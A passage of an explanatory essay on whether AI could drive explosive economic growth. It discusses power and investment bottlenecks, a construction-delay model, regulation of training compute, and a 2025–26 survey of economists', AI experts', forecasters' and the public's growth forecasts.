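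AI companies are already finding it easier to raise money than to obtain power. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), the first four alone plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026. Electricity use is growing far more slowly. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, which is growth of about 15% a year. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting expansion. Even with so much investment, data centres are therefore expected to increase their power use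 at only half the pace of explosive growth, although more efficient chips would let computation grow faster than power use.

Better efficiency may not reduce total demand for power. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each large fall in the cost of AI's output has created so many new uses that total energy consumption has risen, as happened with Watt's more efficient steam engine. AI used about 1% of American electricity in 2024. The median economist in the forecasting study expected 4% by 2030, or 7.4% if AI advanced rapidly.

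### Delays in investment

A power station produces nothing until somebody finishes building it. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment catch up gradually with the amount people set aside. If growth would be G without delays, and the average delay is D years, growth g satisfies

D × g² + g = G.

Because of the squared term, delays reduce growth most when it would otherwise be fastest. The table shows the results, with all growth rates continuously compounded.

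| Average delay | Growth if G is 30% | Growth if G is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 62% |
| 3 years | 19% | 43% |
| 5 years | 16% | 36% |
| 10 years | 13% | 27% |

Erdil and Besiroglu expect construction delays of a few years to cut growth to roughly 60% of what it would have been, and they conclude that the effect is small enough to ignore. The effect is small compared with the uncertainty about the cost of an AI worker. But it would reduce 30% growth to about 18%, which is below Nordhaus's 20% threshold, so delays could prevent a singularity as he defines it. Even with a ten-year delay, though, growth of 13% would be several times today's rate, so construction delays alone can't keep growth ordinary.

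Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years, so 30% is only twice the fastest pace already seen. This comparison understates the difficulty, because China was catching up and could copy foreign factories and buy machines from countries that already made them. The world as a whole has no other economy to copy or buy from. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30% is within reach because AI might help to design and run the construction.

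### Regulation and adoption

Governments could deliberately slow growth by limiting the size of training runs. They could enforce a limit at first, because large runs need huge numbers of chips in conspicuous buildings, but keeping it effective would get harder every year. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from image recognition that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a government that wanted to keep the same ability out of reach would have to lower its limit by a factor of 180 to 10,000 over ten years, and would eventually need to monitor ordinary computers.

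Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They estimate a 10% to 33% chance that regulation prevents explosive growth. Arms control and England's ban on machinery exports are both better guides to regulating the development of AI than to regulating its everyday use, where rules are easier to enforce.

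Slow automation is assigned the same probability, partly because the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains. This assumes that companies use machines soon after they can do the work. Companies may need years to reorganize, retrain staff and replace old equipment, which would spread even the largest gains over a longer period.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections in total. They give five of them a 10% to 33% chance each of preventing explosive growth, and the other four a 1% to 10% chance each. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century higher, at between 33% and 66%, if AI can do most or all human work. They don't treat the objections as independent, because they expect that machine intelligence powerful enough to get round one bottleneck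 could probably get round others. They acknowledge that several bottlenecks could also hold at once if extra intelligence is less useful than they expect.

### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and economists at several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, provides the most detailed evidence about expert opinion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Respondents first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030:

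- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

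AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They then forecast economic growth, both overall and if the rapid scenario came true. The table gives their median forecasts for the United States.

| Group | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 | Low and high forecasts, rapid AI, 2045–49 |
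|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Skilled forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The last column gives the typical respondent's range, with a 10% chance that growth falls below it and a 10% chance that growth exceeds it. Even the upper ends of these ranges are far below 20%, but some AI experts were much more optimistic than the median. If AI progresses rapidly, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of about 10% or more by the late 2040s.

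Economists most often gave slow adoption as the reason for their modest forecasts. The institute's summary says that some compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. The economists expected AI to assist with 10% of working hours by 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and with 24% if progress was rapid. Respondents who forecast the fastest growth tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

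The study also tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about the economy. For growth in the late 2020s, disagreement about how likely each scenario was explained only 0.3% of the total variation in the forecasts, while disagreement about growth within a scenario explained 16%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

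The first figure is small because most economists expect even the rapid AI scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth. The middle half of their answers put the chance of that scenario between 7% and 20%, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. In a later survey, in February 2026, a separate panel of economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main study, but their growth forecasts were almost the same.

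The study may still understate disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so respondents could imagine anything from machines that barely pass the threshold to an intelligence explosion. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth, which may have drawn their forecasts towards the historical average.

The economists' 3.5% is hard to reconcile with the growth models. If robots can do almost any job as cheaply as a person by 2030, most of those models predict a dramatic acceleration well before 2050. Slow construction can't explain the difference, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation the average delay would have to exceed 200 years to reduce growth from 30% to 3.5%. Economists must therefore be counting on other obstacles, such as regulation or very slow adoption, or else doubting the models. Some may also have doubted the scenario. Respondents who didn't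 follow its description most often assumed that AI would advance faster at mental work and more slowly in robotics. If robots lagged, physical work would remain a weak link, and growth of 3.5% would be much easier to explain.
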